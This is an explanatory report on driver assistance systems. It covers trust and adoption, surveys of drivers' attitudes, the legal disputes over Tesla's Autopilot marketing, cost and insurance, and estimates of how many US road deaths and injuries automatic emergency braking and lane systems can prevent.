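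### What it means to trust a car's systems

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual could be harmed. The agent can be another person or a machine.

Trusting a driver assistance system does not always lead someone to buy it. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. A buyer may believe that lane centering works, trust it and intend to get it, but still choose a car without it because the version with it costs $3,000 more.

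Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted its automated navigation too much and did not intervene when the navigation malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators trusted too little and rejected useful automated controllers.

Drivers can also judge each function separately, for example by relying on AEB while still watching lane centering closely. If they judge the car as a whole instead, one bad experience with the cruise control may lead them to distrust all of its functions.

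People base their trust on how well a machine has performed, how it works and why its designers built it. Trust that rests on only one of these can be volatile, according to Lee and See. Someone shopping for a car has usually seen little of how its assistance system performs, and relies on reputation, news reports, sales staff and the system's name. A crash in the news may therefore put off a new buyer more easily than an owner who has used the system for years.

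Researchers use models of technology acceptance to predict who will adopt a product. In the best known, which Fred Davis published in 1989, people's intention to use a technology depends on how useful and how easy to use they think it is. Later versions add influences such as price and the opinions of friends, and researchers who study cars often add trust and perceived risk. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2022) reviewed research that linked perceived benefits and concerns to the adoption of automated vehicles.

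These models are a useful checklist, but much of the evidence for them comes from questionnaires that measure both opinions and intentions. Someone who likes new technology will probably answer all the questions favorably, so a strong correlation does not show that raising trust would raise sales. The models also suit partial automation better than AEB, because ease of use can hardly influence demand for a system that the driver never operates.

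### Attitudes to driver assistance since 2019

The best data on American attitudes come from an annual survey reported in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). The foundation analyzed answers from 1,804 to 2,218 licensed drivers a year, weighted to represent the population. Respondents first watched a video explaining the levels of automation, and the foundation excluded anyone who still reported little or no understanding of them. The remaining drivers are therefore probably better informed than the average car buyer.

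Drivers in the survey chose the level they would be most comfortable with "if cost were no barrier". Depending on the year, 20% to 26% chose Level 2 (partial automation) and 23% or 24% chose Level 3. The only statistically significant trend was a rise in the share choosing Level 2. Trust in Level 2 to help avoid a crash also rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

Drivers were also much less worried about Level 2 than about a car that drives itself everywhere.

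| Concern in 2025 | Level 2 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 47.2% | 80.6% |
| Price | 46.8% | 71.7% |
| Data privacy | 39.6% | 61.4% |
| Hacking | 36.0% | 68.1% |

*Share of drivers who were very or extremely concerned.*

All concerns about Level 2 have declined since 2019, but 44.0% of drivers were still very or extremely concerned that people would rely on it too much, which is a sensible worry given how drivers behave with these systems.

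The foundation also followed 316 people who answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Based on its percentages, the number choosing Level 2 rose from 76 to 100 and the number choosing Level 0 rose from 33 to 38, while the number choosing Level 4 or 5 fell from 107 to 80. This group does not represent the whole country, and individual answers were unstable, with nearly half of those who first chose Level 2 later choosing something else.

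The survey cannot show how much people trust automatic emergency braking (AEB). AEB is a Level 0 system, and the foundation asked about trust only for Level 2 and above. Drivers who chose Level 0 did not necessarily trust AEB, since they may have wanted to do all the driving themselves.

### Do publicized crashes put buyers off?

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla driver in California died in a crash with Autopilot on. The share of Americans afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car was 63% before the high-profile incidents of 2018 and 71% a year after them, according to AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). The later figure was about the same as in April 2018. If each survey had 1,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points.

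Fear had fallen to 55% by 2022 but jumped to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet. AAA's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* reported 66% for 2024. Greg Brannon, AAA's head of automotive research, found the fear unsurprising given the many well-publicized incidents involving current vehicle technology. He may be right, but the surveys have no comparison group of people who had not heard about the incidents.

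These surveys are also about cars that nobody could buy. Attitudes to partial automation, which was already on sale, improved from 2019 to 2025 even though fatal crashes involving Autopilot were often in the news. Trust might have risen faster without those crashes.

Sales figures are also hard to interpret. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash. A driver using Autopilot had bent down to pick up his phone when his Model S ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. The jury held Tesla 33% responsible.

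Tesla nevertheless delivered about 497,000 cars in that quarter, a record at the time. American buyers were hurrying to claim a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 before it expired on September 30, so the record is weak evidence of how they reacted to the verdict.

The effect of the fatal Xiaomi crash in China in March 2025 on sales is just as hard to assess. In June, Xiaomi reported 289,000 orders for its next model, the YU7, within an hour of opening sales. The crash clearly had not destroyed the brand's appeal, but orders for the older model may still have dipped in between. Buyers may also have wanted the YU7 for its price or looks and given little thought to partial automation.

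A moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in company sales. If a carmaker's monthly sales normally vary by 10%, nobody could detect a 3% drop after a crash. Figures for subscriptions to partial automation would be more useful, especially if researchers compared regions where a crash received heavy coverage with those where it did not.

Experiments can isolate the effect of crash news by showing a report of a fatal crash to a random half of the participants. But people's answers minutes after reading such a report poorly predict what they will buy a year later. The claim that publicized crashes deter buyers is plausible, but total sales figures and surveys of fear are weak evidence for it.

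### Whether distrust spreads to emergency braking

A driver who reads about a Ford hitting a stopped car in hands-free mode has good reason to trust partial automation less, but little reason to refuse automatic emergency braking. Lee and See's account suggests that distrust of one will spread to the other if people do not distinguish between them. Carmakers can make this more likely by selling both in one package under one brand name.

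The surveys offer some reassurance, because many people evidently distinguish between kinds of automation. In the AAA survey in which 66% feared self-driving cars, interest in reverse AEB and lane keeping assistance remained high. The AAA Foundation found that trust in Level 2 rose while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with fully automated subways and trains also grew, but comfort with fully automated cars declined.

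However, this evidence mostly concerns distrust of self-driving cars, and does not show whether people who stop trusting Autopilot or BlueCruise also stop trusting AEB. Researchers could find out by asking the same owners about each system before and after a widely reported crash. Interest in a system is also a weak measure of trust, because someone can want AEB and still doubt that it will work.

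Even if distrust spreads, it can now do little to reduce the number of new cars sold with automatic emergency braking (AEB). It would do more harm by leading owners to switch the system off, though few American drivers do this.

### How names and advertising can inflate trust

In AAA's 2023 survey, nearly one in ten American drivers believed they could buy a car that would drive itself while they slept, Self Drive News reported, though no such car was on sale. AAA suggested that the names of existing systems might add to the confusion, which is consistent with its earlier survey on names like Autopilot.

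A name can mislead people even if it is technically accurate. An aircraft's autopilot controls the plane while trained pilots supervise it, which resembles partial automation in a car. But many car buyers know only that an autopilot flies the plane, and they lack the pilots' training.

In a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, two-thirds said that advertising overstates what these systems can do, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). Brembo, a brake manufacturer, paid for the survey, which records only specialists' opinions. Buyers may be more skeptical of advertising than the specialists assume.

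### The disputes over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla in November 2023 of advertising driver assistance as if it were autonomous driving. Tesla's website had described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla later changed the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

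In December 2025, the DMV adopted an administrative law judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was misleading and violated state law. The judge wrote that the name Autopilot followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days, but the DMV gave the company 60 days to stop using the name.

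Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing and avoided a DMV suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It also sued to overturn the false advertising ruling, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. The court does not appear to have decided the case yet.

Tesla argues that nobody could buy either system without seeing clear statements that it does not make the car autonomous. It also complains that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). The complaint about witnesses has some force, because testimony from buyers would have been better evidence of what they understood. The argument about disclaimers is less convincing, because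 a buyer may have decided to buy before reaching them, and someone who borrows the car or buys it used may never see the order page.

In a separate case, a federal judge ruled in August 2025 that Tesla buyers could sue as a group over the company's claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. The claim was on Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024, and the judge thought thousands of people had probably seen it, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

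An appeals court threw out that order in October 2026 (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). It found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*), which does not settle whether the statement was misleading. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

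Courts have also considered whether advertising contributed to deaths. In 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in California when his Model S hit a fire truck at 70 mph, about 12 minutes after Autopilot was engaged. According to the lawsuit, he had believed the car would drive itself. Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. The judge called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and cleared the case for trial, but Tesla settled in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). The settlement is confidential, so it doesn't show how much the name influenced him.

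The Miami verdict is also under appeal. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least to cap the $200 million in punitive damages at three times the compensation of about $43 million. The cap would reduce the total to about $172 million. They argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation.

A Beijing court has held its first hearing in a consumer lawsuit over Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faceing China Lawsuit Over FSD Feature* (2026).

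### Price, repairs and insurance

Drivers are roughly as worried about the price of partial automation as they are about malfunctions. When the AAA Foundation asks people about their preferences, it tells them to ignore cost, so the answers measure what they would like to have rather than what they will pay for.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50% of buyers trust partial automation enough to want it and 40% of those will pay the asking price, so 20% of all buyers get it. If a publicized crash lowers the share who want it to 45%, 18% of buyers get it. If a discount instead raises the share of them who will pay to 60%, 30% of buyers get it. A noticeable loss of trust can therefore affect sales less than an ordinary change in price.

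Tesla has replaced the single $8,000 payment for Full Self-Driving in the United States and Canada with a $99 monthly subscription, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Sues California DMV to Overturn 'False Advertiser' Ruling*. A subscriber would take nearly seven years to spend $8,000. A doubtful driver can now try the system for a month and cancel, so a first purchase requires much less trust. However, a driver can become comfortable with the system in a month, which is usually too little time to learn how it fails.

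Emergency systems have little financial benefit for a single owner. At the PARTS rate of one rear-end striking crash per 4.5 million miles without AEB, an owner who drives 120,000 miles in ten years has a 2.7% chance of such a crash, and AEB would roughly halve that chance. If avoiding the crash is worth $20,000 to the owner, AEB is worth about $270 over those ten years.

This figure is rough, because many minor crashes are never reported to police and $20,000 is an assumption. It also leaves out injuries to people in the other car, which matter to society but may not influence the buyer. Still, it shows why someone could fully trust AEB and reasonably decline a $1,500 package that contains it.

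Repairs can cancel some or all of the saving. A camera behind the windshield may need recalibrating when the glass is replaced, and a radar behind the bumper can break in a minor collision. If recalibration costs $300 and the owner needs it once in ten years, it cancels the entire $270 saving. Buyers rarely know these costs in advance, so the costs probably affect an owner's next purchase more than the first.

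Insurance discounts are unlikely to change many decisions. HLDI found 13% fewer property damage claims for Mazdas with AEB. With that reduction, an insurer's total cost for these claims falls only if the average cost per claim rises by less than 15% (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15). If these claims account for $300 of a yearly premium and their average cost does not change, the insurer can pass on at most $39 a year. Once every car of a model has AEB, that model's normal premium already includes any saving, so the buyer sees no discount.

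### When every car has the system

When carmakers make a system such as AEB standard, buyers get it even if they have never heard of it or doubt that it works. Bundling has a similar but smaller effect, because a person who wants leather seats and a stronger engine may have to buy driver assistance with them. In the Texas household data, driver assistance did not change who bought the more expensive versions, which suggests that many buyers got it as part of a bundle.

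Many owners don't know which driver assistance systems their cars have. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars, according to a catalogue of equipment, came with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. Of these owners, 17.1% wrongly believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% wrongly believed it lacked lane keeping assistance.

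The true shares may be somewhat lower. The researchers checked the catalogue rather than the cars, and half of the participants finished the paid online survey in 189 seconds or less, so some may have answered carelessly. But so many owners are unlikely to have been wrong if the systems had been an important reason for buying the car.

Fitting a system as standard works best when the system needs nothing from the driver. Lane keeping assistance, if switched on, can return a drifting car to its lane even if the owner doesn't know the car has it. Adaptive cruise control does nothing until the driver turns it on. Owners who were right and confident about their equipment more often reported having used the systems or heard about them from the dealer. A short demonstration when the customer collects the car may therefore increase the use of adaptive cruise control more than making it standard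 on another model.

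## How much these systems can reduce national deaths and injuries

If every vehicle in the United States had automatic emergency braking (AEB), road injuries would be roughly 15% lower than if none had it, but road deaths would be only about 3% lower. AEB mainly prevents rear-end crashes, which cause many injuries but few deaths. The full benefit will take about two more decades to achieve because many cars on the road predate the system.

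### Turning effectiveness into a national figure

Three numbers determine how many casualties a system prevents across a country:

Share of casualties avoided = share of casualties in target crashes × effectiveness × share of travel by equipped vehicles

Estimates of a system's national effect compare a country's deaths and injuries with what they would be if no vehicle had the system. For example, if a system prevents half of a type of crash that causes 20% of deaths, and equipped vehicles do 40% of the driving, it prevents 0.5 × 20% × 40%, or 4%, of deaths.

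The formula uses the share of travel rather than the share of vehicles because people drive new cars more than old ones. If half of all cars have AEB and cover 15,000 miles a year each, while the other half cover 9,000, the equipped cars do 62.5% of the driving. Using the share of travel may still overstate the reduction, because if riskier drivers tend to have older cars, the equipped cars would have had a smaller share of crashes than of miles even without AEB.

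### Why halving rear-end crashes saves relatively few lives

NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* sorts US crashes by the first harmful event, such as hitting another vehicle or a tree.

| Type of crash | Share of fatal crashes | Share of injury crashes | How often it is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 7.2% | 27.2% | 1 in 647 |
| Angle (one vehicle hits another's side) | 18.7% | 29.4% | 1 in 198 |
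| Head-on | 11.2% | 5.1% | 1 in 41 |
| Fixed object | 27.5% | 15.1% | 1 in 84 |
| Rollover | 6.7% | 2.7% | 1 in 31 |
| Pedestrian | 18.0% | 3.6% | 1 in 10 |
| Cyclist | 3.0% | 2.9% | 1 in 49 |

In a rear-end crash, both vehicles usually face the same way, so the closing speed is often low, and both have crumple zones and seat belts. Pedestrians have neither protection, and a tree doesn't move when a car hits it. The last column exaggerates the danger of some crash types because police never hear of many minor collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but the contrast is far too large for underreporting to explain.

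If AEB prevented 49% of rear-end crashes at every level of severity, it would avoid 13% of injury crashes and 3.5% of fatal ones. PARTS found that AEB prevented 55.3% of rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% of those with serious or fatal injuries. At those rates, it would avoid 15.0% of injury crashes and 3.0% of fatal ones. In 2023, 15.0% of US road injuries was about 367,000 and 3.0% of road deaths was about 1,200.

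These totals are approximate because the shares are of crashes, not people. This matters little for deaths, since a fatal crash killed 1.09 people on average. An injury crash hurt 1.44 people on average, and rear-end crashes may well hurt more because they involve at least two vehicles, so the injury total could be too low. The totals could also be too high, because the striking vehicle is sometimes a heavy truck or a motorcycle, which AEB in cars cannot stop.

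Even a perfect system could not avoid more than 7.2% of fatal crashes by preventing rear-end collisions alone.

### Adding the systems together

Lane keeping assistance and pedestrian AEB are much less effective than AEB, but they target deadlier crashes. The next table assumes that every vehicle has all three systems. Lane keeping assistance targets crashes in which the first harmful event is a rollover or a collision with a fixed object.

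| System | Fatal crashes: share × effectiveness | Avoided | Injury crashes: share × effectiveness | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | 7.2% × 41.8% | 3.0% | 27.2% × 55.3% | 15.0% |
| Pedestrian AEB | 21.0% × 10.0% | 2.1% | 6.5% × 8.5% | 0.6% |
| Lane keeping assistance | 34.2% × 9.2% | 3.1% | 17.8% × 9.2% | 1.6% |
| All three | | 8.2% | | 17.2% |

Automatic emergency braking accounts for nearly 90% of the injury crashes avoided but just over a third of the fatal ones. For minor crashes, the National Safety Council similarly estimates that systems that avoid frontal collisions account for about 57% of the property damage that driver assistance could prevent.

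For 2023, the totals correspond to about 3,400 deaths and 420,000 injuries. The estimate for deaths is much less certain than the one for injuries. The 9.2% for lane keeping assistance comes from crashes with moderate or worse injuries, and PARTS found no significant reduction in serious and fatal crashes for cars with only lane warning and lane keeping. The confidence interval for pedestrian AEB alone runs from 0.3% to 3.7% of fatal crashes. The target shares also include motorcycle and heavy truck crashes, so 8.2% is more likely too high than too low for the systems PARTS studied.

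The rows can be added because each crash has only one first harmful event, so no crash appears in two rows. The effects of systems that target the same crashes can't simply be added. If one system prevents 20% of a type of crash and another, working independently, prevents 30% of it, together they prevent 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%, because neither can prevent a crash that the other has already prevented. Speed-limit assistance overlaps with everything in the table because speeding contributes to every type of crash.

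PARTS measured the effect of lane keeping assistance in cars that also had lane departure warning, so adding a separate figure for the warning would count its effect twice. The table has no row for partial automation because its benefit is unproven.

The calculation also leaves out angle crashes, which killed about 8,400 people in 2024, more than any other kind of collision between vehicles, according to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*. Some AEB systems can respond to crossing traffic, but PARTS did not estimate how many angle crashes they prevent. Preventing them is probably the largest possible benefit that the calculation omits.

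The three systems already target crash types that make up about 62% of fatal crashes. Their low effectiveness against the deadliest of these types limits how many lives they save. Raising the effectiveness of pedestrian AEB from 10% to 30% would avoid another 4.2% of fatal crashes. Improving AEB to prevent every rear-end crash would have the same effect but be far harder.

### Counting switched-off systems only once

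The effectiveness figures already account for drivers who switch the system off, because PARTS counts their cars as equipped. The formula therefore doesn't need a separate number for the share of drivers who leave the system on.

Suppose 90% of drivers had AEB on when PARTS measured its 49%. If those drivers had the same crash risk as the rest, the effectiveness when on is:

49% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 54%

A forecaster can use either 49% or 54% × 90%, which also gives 49%. Multiplying 49% by 90% gives 44%, which is too low because the 49% already accounts for cars with the system switched off. If half of drivers switched a system off, the same mistake would halve the predicted benefit.

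The calculation should account for any change in the use rate. If a surge in false activations reduced the share of drivers who keep AEB on from 90% to 80%, AEB's overall effectiveness would fall from 49% to about 44%.

### When a gentler system prevents more crashes

A more effective system can prevent fewer crashes than a weaker one if more drivers switch it off. In a hypothetical example, one carmaker tunes its system to prevent 60% of target crashes when on, but 25% of drivers find it intrusive and switch it off. Another carmaker's system prevents only 50% when on, but just 5% of drivers switch it off. Across all drivers, the first system prevents 45% of target crashes and the second prevents 47.5%.

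| | Effectiveness when on | Use rate | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger system | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Gentler system | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |

The stronger system would need a use rate of just over 79% to match the gentler one. If every US car had one of the two systems, and they targeted rear-end crashes, the 2.5-point difference between them would amount to about 11,500 injury crashes a year.

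The gap widens if the people who switch a system off are worse drivers. If they have twice the crash risk of everyone else, the quarter who reject the stronger system would account for 40% of crashes, and that system would prevent only 36% of all crashes. The gentler system would still prevent about 45%.

This trade-off matters little for AEB in the United States, because few drivers turn it off and the coming federal standard will forbid an off switch. It matters more for lane systems. If the 9.2% effectiveness of lane keeping assistance reflects a use rate of 76%, the share that inspectors found at dealerships, then raising use to 95%, as with AEB, would raise effectiveness to 11.5%. In a fully equipped country the size of the United States, that would save about 320 more lives a year without the system steering any better.

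### How long it takes to replace the cars on the road

AEB went from a luxury option to standard equipment on new vehicles in about a decade, but the fleet already on the road changes much more slowly. Around half of the 2019 vehicles in the PARTS crash data had AEB, as did about 90% of light vehicles built in 2022. NHTSA now describes it as standard on almost all new ones.

Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year and had about 306 million registered in 2023, so new vehicles can replace about 5% of the total each year. If owners always scrapped the oldest vehicles first, replacing them all would take 19 years. If they scrapped vehicles at random, replacing 95% would take 56 years. The actual time is between the two, because most scrapped vehicles are old, but some are wrecked when new and some old ones last for decades.

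HLDI, the insurers' data institute, projected that 95% of registered vehicles will have AEB in 2045, Automotive Fleet reports. That is 23 years after nearly all new cars had it. HLDI expected lane departure warning to reach the same level in 2043 and rear cameras in 2039, but headlights that swivel into bends only after 2050. HLDI has since updated its forecasts, but *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) still says that a new feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles, and that crash avoidance systems have therefore had a limited effect on all crashes.

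Model years 2022 to 2026 make up about a quarter of registered vehicles, and earlier cars with AEB may add another tenth. Newer cars are driven more, so vehicles with AEB may account for around 40% of miles driven. If so, AEB now prevents roughly 1.2% of US road deaths and 6% of injuries.

Because cars are replaced slowly, early, weaker versions also stay in use for a long time. A 2022 car whose AEB only just met the industry's voluntary standard may still be on the road in 2040. If NHTSA delays its stricter standard until 2031, and cars that meet it spread as slowly as HLDI expects AEB to, those cars will not make up 95% of vehicles until about 2054.

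Laws can get these systems into new cars sooner, but they can't make drivers scrap old cars any faster. They could delay scrapping if they made new cars much more expensive. Critics, including some in Congress, say advanced safety technology is driving up prices, according to Axios. NHTSA estimated that better AEB software would cost $18 per vehicle, which would hardly make anyone keep an old car longer, though a large package of compulsory equipment might.

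### How forecasts compare with casualty totals

NHTSA forecasts that its AEB standard will save at least 362 lives a year, equal to 0.9% of US road deaths in 2024. The forecast looks small partly because it includes only the improvement over the AEB that carmakers would have fitted anyway. A change of this size is far too small to detect in annual death totals, which fell by 4.3% in 2024 and 6.7% in 2025.

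The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety was much more optimistic in 2023, estimating that driver assistance could prevent nearly 250,000 US deaths from 2021 to 2050, or 22% of those that would otherwise occur. The PARTS results make this hard to believe, because three systems in every vehicle would avoid about 8% of deaths, and for much of that period many vehicles will have none of them. To reach 22%, the systems would have to become several times better at protecting pedestrians and keeping cars on the road.

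The European Commission expected the General Safety Regulation to save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. That is an average of about 1,560 a year from July 2022, when the first requirements took effect, or 8% of the EU's road deaths in 2025. The regulation also covers trucks, buses and protection in a crash, so driver assistance would not have to account for all of these savings. Because the savings start slowly, they would have to be well above 8% in the later years to reach the total.

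EU road deaths were 15% lower in 2025 than in 2019, a fall of about 3,400 a year. Very little of this fall can be due to the regulation, which has applied to all new cars only since July 2024. If new cars replace 5% of all cars each year, about 7.5% of cars had to meet the rules by the end of 2025. Even if the required systems would prevent 8% of deaths when fitted to every car, fitting them to 7.5% of cars would prevent only 0.6% of deaths. Cars that had AEB before the law required it will have prevented some further deaths.

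Forecasts for crashes are easier to reconcile with the evidence. The European thesis predicted a 5.6% reduction from AEB by 2030, which is close to the 6% of injuries that AEB may already be preventing in the United States. A study of Texas registrations found that cars with driver assistance had 11% to 14% fewer accidents of all kinds. Rear-end crashes are 28.5% of all US crashes, so preventing 49% of them would reduce the total by 14%. This calculation and the Texas study use very different methods but give similar results, though the Texas cars had earlier systems and the agreement may be partly luck.

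American road deaths rose by 13% from 2015 to 2024, and the death rate per mile rose by 7%, according to the National Safety Council, which counts somewhat more deaths than NHTSA does. AEB spread to nearly all new cars in those years, but the rise does not mean that it failed. If equipped vehicles did a third of the driving in 2024, all three systems together would have reduced deaths by less than 3%. Without them, deaths would have risen by about 16% instead of 13%.

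### Why the effect is hard to see

Cars with driver assistance replace older ones gradually, so any benefit grows only a little each year. If their share of travel rose by 6 percentage points in a year, deaths would fall by about 0.5% (6% of 8.2%), or a little under 200. That is about 7% of the decline in 2025. Injuries would fall by about 1%, or 25,000. NHTSA estimated that injuries fell by a roughly similar number in 2024, 20,499, but it bases its injury figures on a sample of crash reports and could not rule out that the true change was zero.

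Road deaths also change too unevenly for driver assistance to be the main cause. NHTSA reports that US deaths fell by 2.5% in the first half of 2026 but by only 0.2% in the second quarter. The number of equipped cars kept rising throughout.

Changes in drivers' behavior can easily outweigh gradual improvements in cars. The number of drivers in fatal crashes with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 g/dL rose 35% between 2019 and 2021, from 9,629 to 13,001. The number of car and light-truck drivers in fatal crashes who were not wearing a seat belt rose 30%. Alcohol-impaired driving is involved in 30% of road deaths, so a 10% rise in those deaths would add 3% to the national total. That would offset all the rear-end deaths that automatic emergency braking could prevent if every vehicle had it.

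Deaths in speeding-related crashes fell by 625 in 2024, about a third of the total decline in road deaths that year. Some of those crashes also involved alcohol or people without seat belts, so adding up the deaths for each cause would count some of them more than once. IIHS president David Harkey told Axios that the country needs better roads for pedestrians and cyclists and new policies on speeding and impaired driving, as well as better-equipped cars.

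Americans drove 1.5% more miles in 2024 than in 2023. At a constant death rate per mile, that alone would have increased deaths by 1.5%, about three times the yearly reduction from the spread of driver assistance. More travel accounts for between 5 and 6 percentage points of the 13% rise in deaths since 2015, and a higher death rate per mile accounts for the rest.

**Larger vehicles.** Kay Wakeman, an analyst at IIHS and HLDI, told a repair industry conference in 2024 that crashes were becoming more severe as vehicles grew larger, heavier and faster, while AEB was making them less frequent, according to Autobody News' *Vehicle Characteristics, ADAS Features Shifting Claims Frequency, Severity*. The physics is simple. When a moving vehicle hits a stationary one and the two stay together, the struck vehicle's change in speed is:

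Change in speed = closing speed × striking mass ÷ (striking mass + struck mass)

If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary car of the same weight at 60 km/h, the struck car is pushed to 30 km/h. If a 2,500-kilogram SUV hits it at the same speed, the struck car reaches 37.5 km/h and gains 56% more kinetic energy. A heavier striking vehicle can therefore make a crash severe even when AEB has reduced the impact speed.

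Better emergency care can reduce deaths without any change in the number of crashes. NHTSA is supporting programs that give blood transfusions before patients reach the hospital, and says that these reduce deaths among trauma patients with severe bleeding by 37%. If such programs spread during the same years as automatic emergency braking, total deaths cannot show which saved more lives.

**Behavioral adaptation.** Drivers who feel protected may take more risks, and the PARTS results for AEB would miss any resulting increase in crashes other than rear-end ones. If drivers with AEB had 2% more of every other crash type, the reduction in injury crashes in a fully equipped country would shrink only from 15.0% to 13.5%. The reduction in fatal crashes would shrink from 3.0% to 1.1%, because most deaths occur in crashes that AEB does not target. The Texas results make a large effect of this kind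 unlikely for crashes in general, but they are inconclusive about deaths.

Researchers are more likely to find the effect of AEB by comparing types of crashes than by watching national totals. If equipped vehicles account for 40% of driving, AEB should reduce rear-end crashes by about 20% but total deaths by only about 1%. Changes in alcohol use, travel and weather affect most types of crashes at once, so they can hide a 1% change in deaths much more easily than a 20% fall in rear-end crashes relative to other crashes.
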